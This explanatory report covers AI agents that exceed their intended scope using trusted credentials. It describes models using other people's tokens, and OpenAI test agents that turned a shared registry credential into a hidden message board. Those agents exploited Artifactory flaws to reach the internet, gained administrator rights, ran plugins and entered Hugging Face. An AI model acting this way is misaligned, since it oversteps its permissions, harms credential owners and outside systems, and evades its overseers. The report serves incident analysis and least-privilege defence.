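# AI agents that exceed their intended scope with trusted access, and why the extent of such incidents is hard to establish

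## Trusted access, intended scope and what an investigation must establish

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a browser or a company's own software. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps and takes them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe agents as systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision to reach complex goals. The operator is the organisation or person that deploys an agent and decides what it is for.

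An agent can do little without access, so operators give it passwords, keys and permissions, much as they would an employee or an ordinary program. That access is usually broader than the task requires. An agent can therefore do things that its operator never wanted but that every system involved allowed, and investigators later find records full of successful requests from a known account. In May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, listed privilege and accountability among the main risks of agents. The problem became urgent that July, when agents being tested at OpenAI got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

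### How an agent acts through tools and credentials

A language model on its own only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text turns into action. The software around the model gives it a list of tools with descriptions. The model writes a structured call that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the software executes it. The result is added to the text the model works from, where it can influence the next call. A long task may take dozens of rounds.

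A system that receives a call normally requires a credential, such as a password, key or token, as proof of who is calling and what the caller may do. An ordinary credential does not describe the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission to read files does not specify the purpose of the reading, which documents matter, a limit on the number of calls or when the job is finished.

Software usually has a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. For decades, the program behind such an account did the same few things every day, so the account's name was a fair guide to its behaviour. The name is a much poorer guide to an agent's behaviour, because an agent chooses its operations as it goes. A shared credential, which several agents or programs use, makes the problem worse because the receiving system cannot tell them apart.

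Agent incidents often involve two pieces of company infrastructure, registry proxies and workflows. Programmers assemble most software from ready-made components, which programs download from servers called package registries. Many companies run a registry proxy, an internal copy of a registry that fetches components from outside on request, so that machines without internet access can still install them. A workflow is an automated sequence of steps, such as building and testing code, that starts on a trigger and runs with its own permissions. If changing the code triggers a workflow, an agent permitted only to edit code can start a process with access to keys the agent does not have.

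Delegation passes authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another. In a prompt injection, somebody places text in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction.

These activities leave two kinds of record, audit logs and transcripts. An audit log is a system's record of which account did what and when. NIST's standard list of what an audit entry must establish, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, covers the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved, but not the purpose. A transcript is the agent's own record of its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results, so it is more likely to show why something happened. The summary an agent writes when it finishes is separate from both and can be wrong. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their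 own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber describes agents that delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine. He advises companies to log every action at system level, in a store the agent cannot alter, and to check the agent's summary against that log.

### Permitted, intended, done and recorded

Four sets of actions are easy to run together:

- *P*, the permitted scope: everything the agent's credentials technically allow.
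- *I*, the intended scope: what the operator meant the agent to do for the task at hand.
- *A*, the actions the agent actually took.
- *R*, the actions that appear in the records.

Overreach is an action inside the permitted scope but outside the intended scope. If *A* is the set of actions the agent took, *P* the set it was permitted to take and *I* the set it was intended to take, its overreach is (*A* ∩ *P*) \ *I*.

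An administrator can in principle determine *P* from each system's configuration, though this may be tedious. *I* is harder to determine because often nobody has written it down. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "triage these tickets", which conveys a goal but omits the operations, objects, recipients and time limits that a machine would need to check compliance. An investigator wants to know *A* but cannot observe it directly, and so has to work from *R*. *R* may lack part of *A*, and where programs share a credential, the entries under that credential also include actions by somebody else's software.

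A break-in differs from overreach because the intruder, human or agent, exploits a flaw to make a system do something its own access rules forbid, so the action lies outside *P*. The remedy is to fix the flaw. Overreach involves no such flaw, so the remedy is to narrow the permission or state the task better. An agent that finds and uses somebody else's password falls between the two. The system works as designed when it accepts the password, but this is still not overreach, because nobody issued that credential to the agent. A single run can include all of these, so investigators have to classify each action separately.

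Industry usage is looser. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) uses "scope violation" for any case in which an agent goes beyond the task, authority or access boundaries meant for it, so the term covers both overreach and break-ins. In its first example, a purchasing agent deployed to suggest suppliers emails one of them a request for a quote. This is overreach if the agent's account has permission to send mail.

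An agent's overreach can count as a security incident under the definition in NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). The definition covers occurrences that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and those that violate law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. A policy violation requires no intruder or flaw, but an operator who never set a limit will struggle to show that the agent broke one. All seven of NIST's examples involve an attacker, which suggests that incident responders have mostly trained for such cases.

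### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* gave computer security a name for misdirected authority. It tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it save these statistics, Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

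Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds something wrong with each:

- The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers have good reasons to name such files.
- It cannot refuse its own directory either, since some customers may have legitimate access to it.
- A list of forbidden names would need a new entry for every new sensitive file.

By Hardy's account, the code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. After that, the compiler had authority from both the customer and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had authority, but not what it was using that authority for. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a particular file and carries the right to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a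 capability for the output file, and the compiler uses only that capability to write the output.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the pattern as one in which a user who lacks some right over an object sends a request to a deputy that has the right, and the deputy exercises it as a consequence. An AI agent can easily be such a deputy. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to show everyone's salary. With prompt injection, the request comes from whoever wrote the email or web page the agent reads. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes that case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The pattern is not specific to AI, but according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are particularly prone to it because developers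 generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them.

Surapani and colleagues list three ways in which an agent differs from Hardy's compiler. An agent's choices depend on the wording it is given and partly on chance, whereas the compiler followed fixed code. Its authority is spread over users, operators, other agents and outside services, while the compiler's came from two places on one machine. An agent may also meet the harmful request buried in a document, whereas Hardy's customer typed the file name as an explicit argument. The element of chance makes incidents harder to investigate. Tymshare could have run the compiler again with the same input and seen it overwrite the same file, but a second run of an agent may turn out differently and establish nothing about the first.

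A more important difference for overreach is that an agent can misapply its authority without an improper request from anyone. The operator can hold every right in question and give an honest instruction, with no planted text, and the agent can still take a step that the operator would have refused. The definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* does not cover this case, because it requires a requester who lacks the right. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* implies that an agent should act with the user's permissions instead of its own, but this would not help either, since the user's permissions would have allowed the step. Hardy's account still supports a narrower and probably more useful point, that a system which checks authority but ignores purpose has no basis for refusing a wrong use of a valid right or for marking it in the log.

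Researchers are trying to make purpose checkable. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes permissions that specify a purpose, the operations allowed and where data may go. These permissions can only shrink as one agent passes them to another. The paper does not claim to infer what a person meant from an instruction in plain language, so *I* must still be defined some other way. Booth and colleagues asked the public how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how organisations could log that intent verifiably and tie each action back to a human authorisation. In a later post that draws on the replies, NIST remarks that identity management has had many of these difficulties for decades. That is true of broad and shared accounts, but less obviously true of intent, which was easier to guess when a service account ran one predictable program.

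### What an investigation must establish

NIST asks analysts to determine the sequence of events, the assets involved in each event and the root causes. For agents the Cloud Security Alliance adds the instruction that started the behaviour, the agent's interpretation of it and the steps in between. Put together, and extended to people outside the company, this comes to six questions:

- Which actions did the agent take, including any that left no entry in a log?
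- Which systems and data did those actions reach? Data that an agent only read or copied counts too.
- Which agent was it, and which run of that agent?
- On whose instruction did it act: the operator's, a user's, another agent's, or that of a stranger who had planted text?
- Over what period? The action that somebody noticed need not be the first.
- Which outsiders did it affect, such as customers, suppliers or companies whose systems the agent entered?

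Attribution means establishing which agent, run, instruction and organisation caused an action. Incident scope means the systems, data, accounts, period and outside parties that an incident affected. Attribution often has to come first. If investigators cannot separate the agent's actions from those of other programs on the same account, they must either treat the account's whole history as suspect or leave something out. Surapani and colleagues use "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls without a credential because the calls look legitimate. NIST says that determining an incident's magnitude is often "one of the most challenging aspects" of the work. That statement is about incidents in general, most of which have an intruder whose actions stand out at least a little.

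In a case of suspected overreach, the investigator must also establish whether the action was wrong. This is mostly clear in a break-in, because exploiting a flaw is hard to mistake for routine work. A permitted action is wrong only in relation to the intended scope *I*, so the investigator has to reconstruct what the operator wanted, sometimes from a one-line instruction and the operator's memory of it.

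### An invented example

In this invented example, a software firm keeps its code in 200 repositories, each of which stores the code for one program or part of a program, together with its history. The firm deploys an agent to keep outside components up to date in 40 of these repositories. The agent looks up new versions in a package registry, edits the files that list the components and starts the tests. It shares a service account with two other automations. The account can write to all 200 repositories and start workflows that hold a deployment key, the credential used to put new code into live service.

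The permitted scope therefore includes 160 repositories where the agent has no task. Even in the other 40, the account may change any file, although the operator intended it to change only the component lists. Nobody at the firm ever decided whether the agent may start a workflow that deploys code.

Suppose the audit log shows that the account wrote to one of the 160 repositories, which the access rules allowed. The entry gives only a time, a repository and an account name, so any of the three programs could have made the change. The change is routine if one of the other automations made it as part of its job in that repository, but it is overreach if the agent made it. In that case, the firm also has to find out whether the change started a workflow and whether it reached customers through the deployment key.

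## How agents come to hold credentials that reach beyond their task

The invented firm's agent can write to 160 repositories where it has no work, and this can happen without anyone being careless. An agent can get access in four ways: somebody grants it for the task, the agent inherits it from the user who runs it, the agent shares it with other software, or the agent finds a credential while working. In each case, it matters what a person approved and how far the resulting access exceeds that approval.

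### Access granted for the task

In the most deliberate case, an administrator or a user issues a credential so that an agent can do a particular job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a service that hosts code. A user asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user connects the agent with a classic personal access token, a broad kind of GitHub key, that carries the general repository permission, the agent can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, including 16 that can make changes.

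A GitHub token that could only read that one repository would have been enough for this task. But the user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and then to work in a different repository. Someone who plans to give an agent varied work has a sensible reason to issue one broad token instead of a new one for each task.

Excess permissions were common before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of theirs. They also cite the explanation that the excess persists because the holders never use most of it. Relying on permissions to go unused is reasonable with a predictable program, but much less so with an agent.

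### Why permissions are coarse

Even a careful administrator can grant only the permissions that the receiving system can express. An access token usually specifies a system and a type of operation, but seldom a purpose. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorise one program to act on an account at another service without giving it the password. If a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. It cannot check that the amount and recipient match the user's instruction, or that the user wanted only one payment, so the same token would also authorise a later transfer to a stranger.

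Sharma and colleagues argue that finer permissions, such as "transfers up to $500", cannot close the gap between what an agent's credentials allow and what its task requires. An agent told to pay $100 could still pay $499. Amounts, recipients and accounts also combine in far too many ways to list. Some values are not known when the user gives permission. For example, "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase" depends on a balance that the agent must first look up. A proposed extension to OAuth allows a permission to carry specific values, but every call then needs its own permission, so the user must again confirm each step.

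Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's figure that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Some of those requests must have been reasonable, so the figure does not measure carelessness, but it suggests that an approved prompt is weak evidence that somebody considered the action.

The same limit applies to the hypothetical repository agent. Suppose its code host can grant write access only to whole repositories. The administrator can cut the agent's access from 200 repositories to the 40 where it has work, which is well worth doing. But no setting can restrict the agent to editing the component lists in those 40, or to editing them only when a newer version of a component has come out. If the agent rewrote a login page, the host would accept the change just as it would a routine update.

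### Access inherited from a user

An agent that runs on an employee's computer often works through the employee's logins. The company approved that access for a person, to cover everything the job might involve. The employee may start an agent without thinking about which logins it can use. If a programmer at the invented firm ran the update agent from a laptop, the agent's permitted scope could include the programmer's email and the customer support system, neither of which has anything to do with software components.

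*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes agents that act indistinguishably from their users. It recommends explicit delegation instead, in which the agent proves what part of the user's authority it holds and remains identifiable as an agent. The paper also discusses how users express approval. In ordinary software, a click or a completed form records fairly clearly what the user wanted. But a user may give an agent a forwarded email thread and one line of instruction, and the agent has to work out how much authority that conveys.

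Employees have long had more access than any one task requires, restrained partly by fear of consequences. Parkinson and colleagues describe earlier schemes that gave people a budget for risky access and expected them to use it cautiously, because people who used more of it were more likely to be audited. They note that an agent does not fear an audit, so any budget for it must be enforced technically.

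### Access shared with other software

A credential that several programs share must permit everything any of them needs, so each program gets the combined access of all of them. At the invented firm, one of the other automations might add licence notices to all 200 repositories and the other might publish releases, and both would have good reason for their access. The update agent gets that access too when it joins the account, although nobody who approved it was thinking about an agent. OpenAI's test agents used a shared credential for an internal package registry in this way to leave one another messages, without exploiting a flaw.

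Agents can also benefit from each other's access without sharing a credential. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that Arrakis Security, a company that examines agents for its customers, found some agents that could pass a task to another agent that had different credentials. The first agent gets back output that it could not have produced with its own permissions. A review of the first agent's credentials would not reveal this indirect access.

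Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's *effective authority* as every operation it can cause on any resource, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. An administrator who lists only the credentials issued to the agent will usually underestimate this authority.

### Credentials found along the way

Many tokens work for whoever presents them, so an agent that can open a file containing such a token can gain the access it grants. Exposed credentials are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. The survey found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and 2,117 of those were valid. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers built on that protocol, which found that 53% rely on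 fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% use OAuth.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, describes two cases from the company's own offices. In one, an employee asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, which is a proposal to merge a change into a repository. The model had no valid login. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced personal access token that it knew belonged to a different user, and used the token without asking the employee to log in or getting the owner's approval.

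In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for this. On the computer where it was running, it found its user's token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, and used it to ask a Slack bot a question in a public channel, so the message came from the user's account. This case is harder to classify than the GitHub case because the token was on a machine where the model had deliberately been given broad permissions. It could be described as inherited access that the user never expected the model to use.

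Staff reports revealed these cases. Anthropic also ran an automated monitor over roughly 10% of the model's actions in internal coding work and found occasional similar incidents, including some in which the model used overly broad permissions after narrower ones failed. The card gives no rate, so it shows that the behaviour occurs in real work but gives little indication of how often.

The tokens in OpenAI's cases belonged to people outside the company. On 13 May 2026, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not find through public searches. It guessed that the file might have come from Hugging Face and looked for it there using a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token. OpenAI had given this experiment internet access, so the agent could reach the site without breaking out of its environment. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used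 them to make write requests, which created a repository on Hugging Face. One agent then used a token to set up a small web proxy, a program that relays internet traffic, on Hugging Face's application hosting service.

The use of strangers' tokens changed between 13 and 26 May. Looking for a file with a stranger's token may leave the account unchanged, while creating a repository adds something the owner did not make. OpenAI reports no evidence that the activity of 26 May was connected with the July break-in, but the July events included a similar find. On 10 July an agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the credentials where other agents could pick them up.

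One experiment gives a rough idea of how readily models use a credential that belongs to someone else. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions off partway through and had the tested model continue each one while a second model played the user and wrote the tool results. The simulated user asked the tested model to open a pull request. The model's own credential failed, and a nearby file contained a valid one belonging to a named colleague. The three models tested each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often.

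These rates probably underestimate how often a model uses such a credential once it has seen it, because in some runs the model never came across it. The sessions were also simulations, which could have raised or lowered the rates. In one DeepSeek run, the model noted in its reasoning that switching accounts might be risky, but switched anyway and opened the pull request under the colleague's name. When the user objected, the model used the colleague's account again to close the pull request.

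All of these cases began with a missing login, tool or file, or a rejected credential. This fits a broader finding. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models that could choose between more and less powerful tools. Most of the models chose more privilege than the task needed in a non-trivial share of cases, and they did so considerably more often when the weaker tools failed.

### Survey figures on excess and dormant access

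The figures on how much excess access companies tolerate come largely from vendors, which have an interest in large numbers. 1Password, which sells credential management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June 2026. As told in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, the results were:

- Agents reach data outside their approval at about four in ten organisations.
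- The data that agents touched came to about double what people had approved.
- 40% of developers give agents persistent access, which stays live after the task ends.
- 33% of developers who use agents said that their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to overprivileged non-human identities.

These figures come from survey answers, and respondents could answer the first two questions well only if they knew both what somebody had approved and what the agents had reached. One network administrator in the survey called the company's audit trails for non-human accounts "basically nonexistent". The last figure also includes ordinary service accounts with no agent behind them, since these count as "non-human identities". The most concrete evidence is an anecdote from someone who runs IT operations, whose agent had overly broad permissions and drew data from the wrong system.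 The company took a while to trace the inaccurate reports that resulted.

Arrakis Security analysed thousands of agents in its customers' live environments over 12 weeks, instead of surveying people. Help Net Security reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days. Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 44% that had not run in 180 days is the better measure of abandonment. Nineteen percent used non-expiring keys stored in the agent's configuration. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start in response to an unsigned request from outside the organisation.

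The company's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". Arrakis's customers are not a random sample of companies, and firms that hire an agent security company may be more worried, or more careful, than most. Still, the 180-day figure is based on recorded runs rather than opinion. Abandoned agents also have excess access for a reason that has little to do with coarse permissions, which is that they keep their permissions after they no longer have any intended task.

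### Credentials limited to one task

The standard remedy is an old principle, least privilege: a program should have only the access its job requires. Companies usually apply it by role. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, explains that they settled for roles because changing a person's permissions for every task takes too much human time. An agent's task arrives as text that software can process, so a program could in principle decide on the permissions each time. The designs differ, but the process runs roughly as follows:

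1. A user or operator gives the agent a task, and a separate program, the issuer, receives the description too.
2. A person or a predictive model works out which operations the task needs, and on which resources.
3. The issuer checks this list against limits that the owner set beforehand and strikes out anything beyond them.
4. The issuer creates a token for the remaining operations, with an expiry time. GitHub can already issue tokens to software that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.
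5. The agent's tools present the token, and the receiving system enforces it like any other.
6. If the task turns out to need more, the agent asks the issuer, which can grant the request, refuse it or refer it to a person.
7. The access ends when the token expires or when the agent gives it up early.

The agent at the invented firm currently has constant write access to 200 repositories, instead of getting write access to one repository for an hour when it has an update to make.

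Parkinson and colleagues would add a price to access so that an agent can compare the access that different plans require. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. An operation of weight *w* is available for at most 60/*w* minutes at a time, which allows an hour for reading and 20 minutes for writing. Extra access uses up a budget for every minute the agent holds it, and the price rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination. In their example, the combination is untrusted text, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. When *k* of these three are present, the issuer multiplies the price by 1/(1 − *k*/3), which is 1.5 for one and 3 for two. The issuer refuses any access that would add the third.

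The paper's worked example is an agent that fixes a failing build in a public repository. Public issues count as untrusted text, so reading the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository opens an outside channel, so reading and writing together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first and requests write access only after diagnosing the fault holds write access for 6 minutes and spends 93 units, including a small surcharge for repeated requests. Requesting both at the start, for 20 minutes, would cost 240 units. These numbers come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and the paper acknowledges that it is an open question whether real agents would respond to such prices.

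Even a short-lived credential can be misused, because an agent can disclose data in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore forbid irreversible operations or require approval for each use. South notes that long tasks can outlast their tokens, and whatever renews the tokens must not in effect restore standing access.

### What narrow credentials cost in failed tasks

Narrow tokens stop misuse when somebody has defined the task correctly. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, recorded the requests that models made after exposure to malicious instructions and submitted each request under both broad and task-limited permissions. With the broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the decisions led to harmful execution, depending on the model. With task-limited permissions, none did. But Hagverdiyev supplied the correct permissions for each task by hand. In a small extension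 of the experiment that also counted completed tasks, models completed 5 of 24 under broad permissions and 6 of 24 under narrow ones. There were too few successes to show that narrow permissions don't reduce task completion.

Noyan tested the harder step, predicting which permissions a task will need from only a description of it. The data were 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments, each task labelled with the minimum permissions it required out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that was shown six examples. At their main settings, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks and Haiku did so in 11%. Haiku granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

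Before the experiments, Noyan decided that real use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to be missing a needed permission and an average precision of at least 0.90 across the 15 types. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

The security gain was still large. Noyan weighted each permission by risk and compared each system's total exposure with that of an agent that holds all 15 permissions. Limits by department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the small model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. However, the measure also counts permissions removed by mistake as gains, so an agent with no access at all would score 100%. In the combined system, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

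No agent carried out these tasks, so the percentages count missing permissions, not observed failures. A live agent might find another way, or ask. But the invented tasks came with a definite list of requirements, and real work often does not. When the invented firm's agent installs a new version of a component, the tests may fail because the new version has renamed a function. The agent must then edit the program's own code, which nobody could have inferred from the instruction "update this component".

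Much of the remaining error in Noyan's test came from coarse permissions. A single permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. It covers both harmless and sensitive data, so even a better predictor could not grant access to one without the other. Coarse permissions also blocked legitimate work. In case an attacker got past the predictor, Noyan wrote a rule that removed web access from any agent able to read uploaded files. Every department could read uploaded files by default, so the rule stopped 28 of the 90 data and analytics tasks, none of which needed to read one.

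*SkillScope* (2026) tested two ways of restricting skills, which are packaged instructions and code that an agent loads for a type of job. Deleting the excessive actions outright substantially disrupted legitimate tasks. Allowing them only when the current task called for them preserved completion in all 249 tasks and suppressed about 89% of the excessive actions. Sharma and colleagues go further by having each service use the user's request to derive the exact call it should receive. If a user asks to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the service accepts a payment of $100 but queries one of $101. Their system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in a benchmark and blocked all 634 altered calls.

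That result assumes an unambiguous request and services that run language models able to interpret it. "Send $100 to Bob" is unambiguous, but a good deal of the work people give to agents looks more like "Keep the components up to date." Hagverdiyev, like Sharma and colleagues, reported perfect scores after starting from a settled account of what the task allows. Noyan's model had to predict what the task allows, and the failures appeared in those predictions. Narrow credentials therefore seem well worth having for repetitive jobs with known requirements, but much harder to apply to the open-ended jobs companies want agents to do.

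Narrow permissions also do nothing about credentials that the issuer did not issue. Parkinson and colleagues say their guarantees hold only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. An agent that uses a coworker's token from a nearby file bypasses the issuer. Narrow permissions may even lead an agent to look for such a token more often, because they produce more refusals. In Anthropic's GitHub case, the model went searching because it had no working login.

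## How agents turned a package registry into a message board and an internet route

Unlike the model in Anthropic's GitHub case, the agents that OpenAI trained and tested in spring and summer 2026 had a working login to one internal server, a package registry. They used it to leave messages for one another, and they also broke into the server through several flaws. Messages helped agents with the break-ins, so each step has to be classified separately.

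### What a registry proxy does

OpenAI runs each training or test task in a container, a closed-off environment that behaves like a small computer. The agent inside gets a command line, and many tasks require it to install software from public package registries. Connecting to those registries directly would require internet access, which an agent could also use to look up answers or contact strangers' systems. OpenAI therefore connected the containers to a registry proxy, its own installation of Artifactory. Tasks that needed web pages could use a separate service, WebCache, which fetched them under central controls. OpenAI writes that these controls were also meant to address "insufficient attribution or visibility" in models' network activity.

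A registry proxy normally handles a request like this:

1. A program in a container asks for a package by name and version.
2. The proxy looks in its cache, the store of copies it has already fetched.
3. If it finds no copy, it sends a request of its own to the outside registry.
4. It saves what comes back in the cache and passes a copy to the container.
5. The next program that asks for the same package gets the saved copy.

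So even a container's request to read a package can cause an outside connection at step 3 and a write at step 4. The proxy cannot work without both. An Artifactory permission name reflects this. BeyondMachines' *JFrog Artifactory repository manager vulnerability allows cache poisoning attack*, an advisory about an older flaw, mentions a permission called "Deploy/Cache" for repositories that mirror outside ones.

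The cache is also shared, so that one download can serve everybody. Artifactory does not isolate its users' activity from one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two employees of the AI evaluation organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research. An agent could therefore see which packages other agents were fetching. This is harmless and sometimes useful among a company's programmers, but OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation, even though it had connected their separate containers to one shared store.

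### Notes left in files

OpenAI's chronology begins at 07:59 UTC on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to Artifactory, the first known case of an agent storing an arbitrary file there. The entry doesn't include the agent's task, the file's contents or a motive, and it mentions no flaw, so there is too little information to tell whether the write was overreach or a by-product of something routine.

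The next event is better documented. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several Google Drive links. It could not open them because it had no internet access, though OpenAI had not intended to set an impossible task. The agent tried server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to send a request to somewhere the requester cannot reach. A registry proxy is an obvious target for this because it routinely sends outside requests. The attempted break-in failed, but it accidentally left a file on Artifactory.

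On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it stored a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. The agents came across the notes while browsing Artifactory's file listings, according to software developer Simon Willison's timeline of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. A note stayed on the server after its author's run had ended, so agents could communicate without running at the same time.

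The agents built this message board with the shared registry credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. This was overreach because they misused access they had been given and did not exploit a flaw.

Accounts of the credential differ slightly. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a blog post by Artifactory's maker, calls it "an upload credential left behind", which suggests that somebody should have removed it. OpenAI says that many of its workloads shared the credential by design, and in its chronology it calls the credentials it later withdrew "reader" credentials. That label is easier to reconcile with the ability to store files on a proxy, where fetching a file leads to storing it.

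If the agents wrote their notes with a separate upload permission, OpenAI could have removed it as a precaution without affecting package installation. If the ability to write came with the ability to fetch, removing it would have stopped packages from installing too. OpenAI does not say which permission the May notes relied on, but the agents' behaviour in July suggests that removing an upload permission would not have been enough.

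### A route to the internet

On 26 May, at 18:24 UTC, agents succeeded at what an agent had tried on 8 May. They exploited a flaw that let them choose where Artifactory sent its requests, so the server could fetch material from the internet for containers that had no connection of their own. This was a break-in because it bypassed OpenAI's network rules. The agents relied partly on information from the message board, although posting there had not required a flaw.

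It is less clear how freely agents could use the route at first. OpenAI's entry for 26 May describes Artifactory as a relay to "arbitrary external hosts", but a later entry gives 4 June as the date of the first relayed request to an arbitrary destination. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy, but the May requests may have worked only for some kinds of address. On 12 June, agents also got the server to send a request to its own internal interface, which returned its version number. By the morning of 26 June they were posting instructions for the technique on the board.

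Investigators also have to distinguish between two routes that agents took to the internet on 26 May. The agents that used strangers' Hugging Face tokens that evening went through WebCache, not Artifactory. Investigators who attributed all of that day's outside traffic to the Artifactory flaw would misclassify those agents' connections.

An outside connection from Artifactory was not suspicious in itself, because the server was meant to make such connections. An internal OpenAI team noticed both the message board and some disallowed internet access at about this time, but the board continued.

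### Administrator access and the outage

The next escalation happened on 26 June during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. At 20:15 UTC, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens, which let anyone with the ordinary shared credential obtain an administrator's. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. OpenAI showed one agent's reasoning at Black Hat, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a line from it: "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" The agent evidently understood that its credential was not supposed to give it administrator rights.

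The agents then installed plugins, small programs that add functions to the server, and from 29 June they used these to run their own commands on it. Administrators are allowed to create accounts and install plugins, so an investigator who looked only at the records for 29 June might see an administrator using a standard feature. The investigator could recognize this as part of a break-in only by tracing the account back to 26 June and finding that it got its administrator rights through a flaw.

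Meanwhile, agents were also posting messages outside ordinary files. METR read the transcript of the agent that OpenAI believes was the first to get administrator access. In it, the agent comes across a bulletin board that other agents had made from "properties", the labels that Artifactory can attach to stored items. Agents with unrelated tasks were using these labels to help one another. OpenAI's chronology also lists a two-way exchange between agents on a second Artifactory server on 17 June, so an investigator who found one board could not assume it was the only one.

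Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity overloaded Artifactory and made the server unavailable. OpenAI does not attribute the outage to a further flaw. Responders had looked into an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. This time they found the unauthorised administrator account and the plugins, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

A rebuilt server went into service early on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable token functions and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. The new server's cache also started empty, without the old messages. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

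JFrog praises the speed of this work and says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". That is about right if the event was the outage, but agents had by then held administrator access for eight days. The repairs also addressed the flaws and the credential more thoroughly than the messages. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or appreciate its significance.

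### The board returns in directory names

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. OpenAI attributes this to a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Like the flaw of 26 May, it let agents send requests to the internet through the server.

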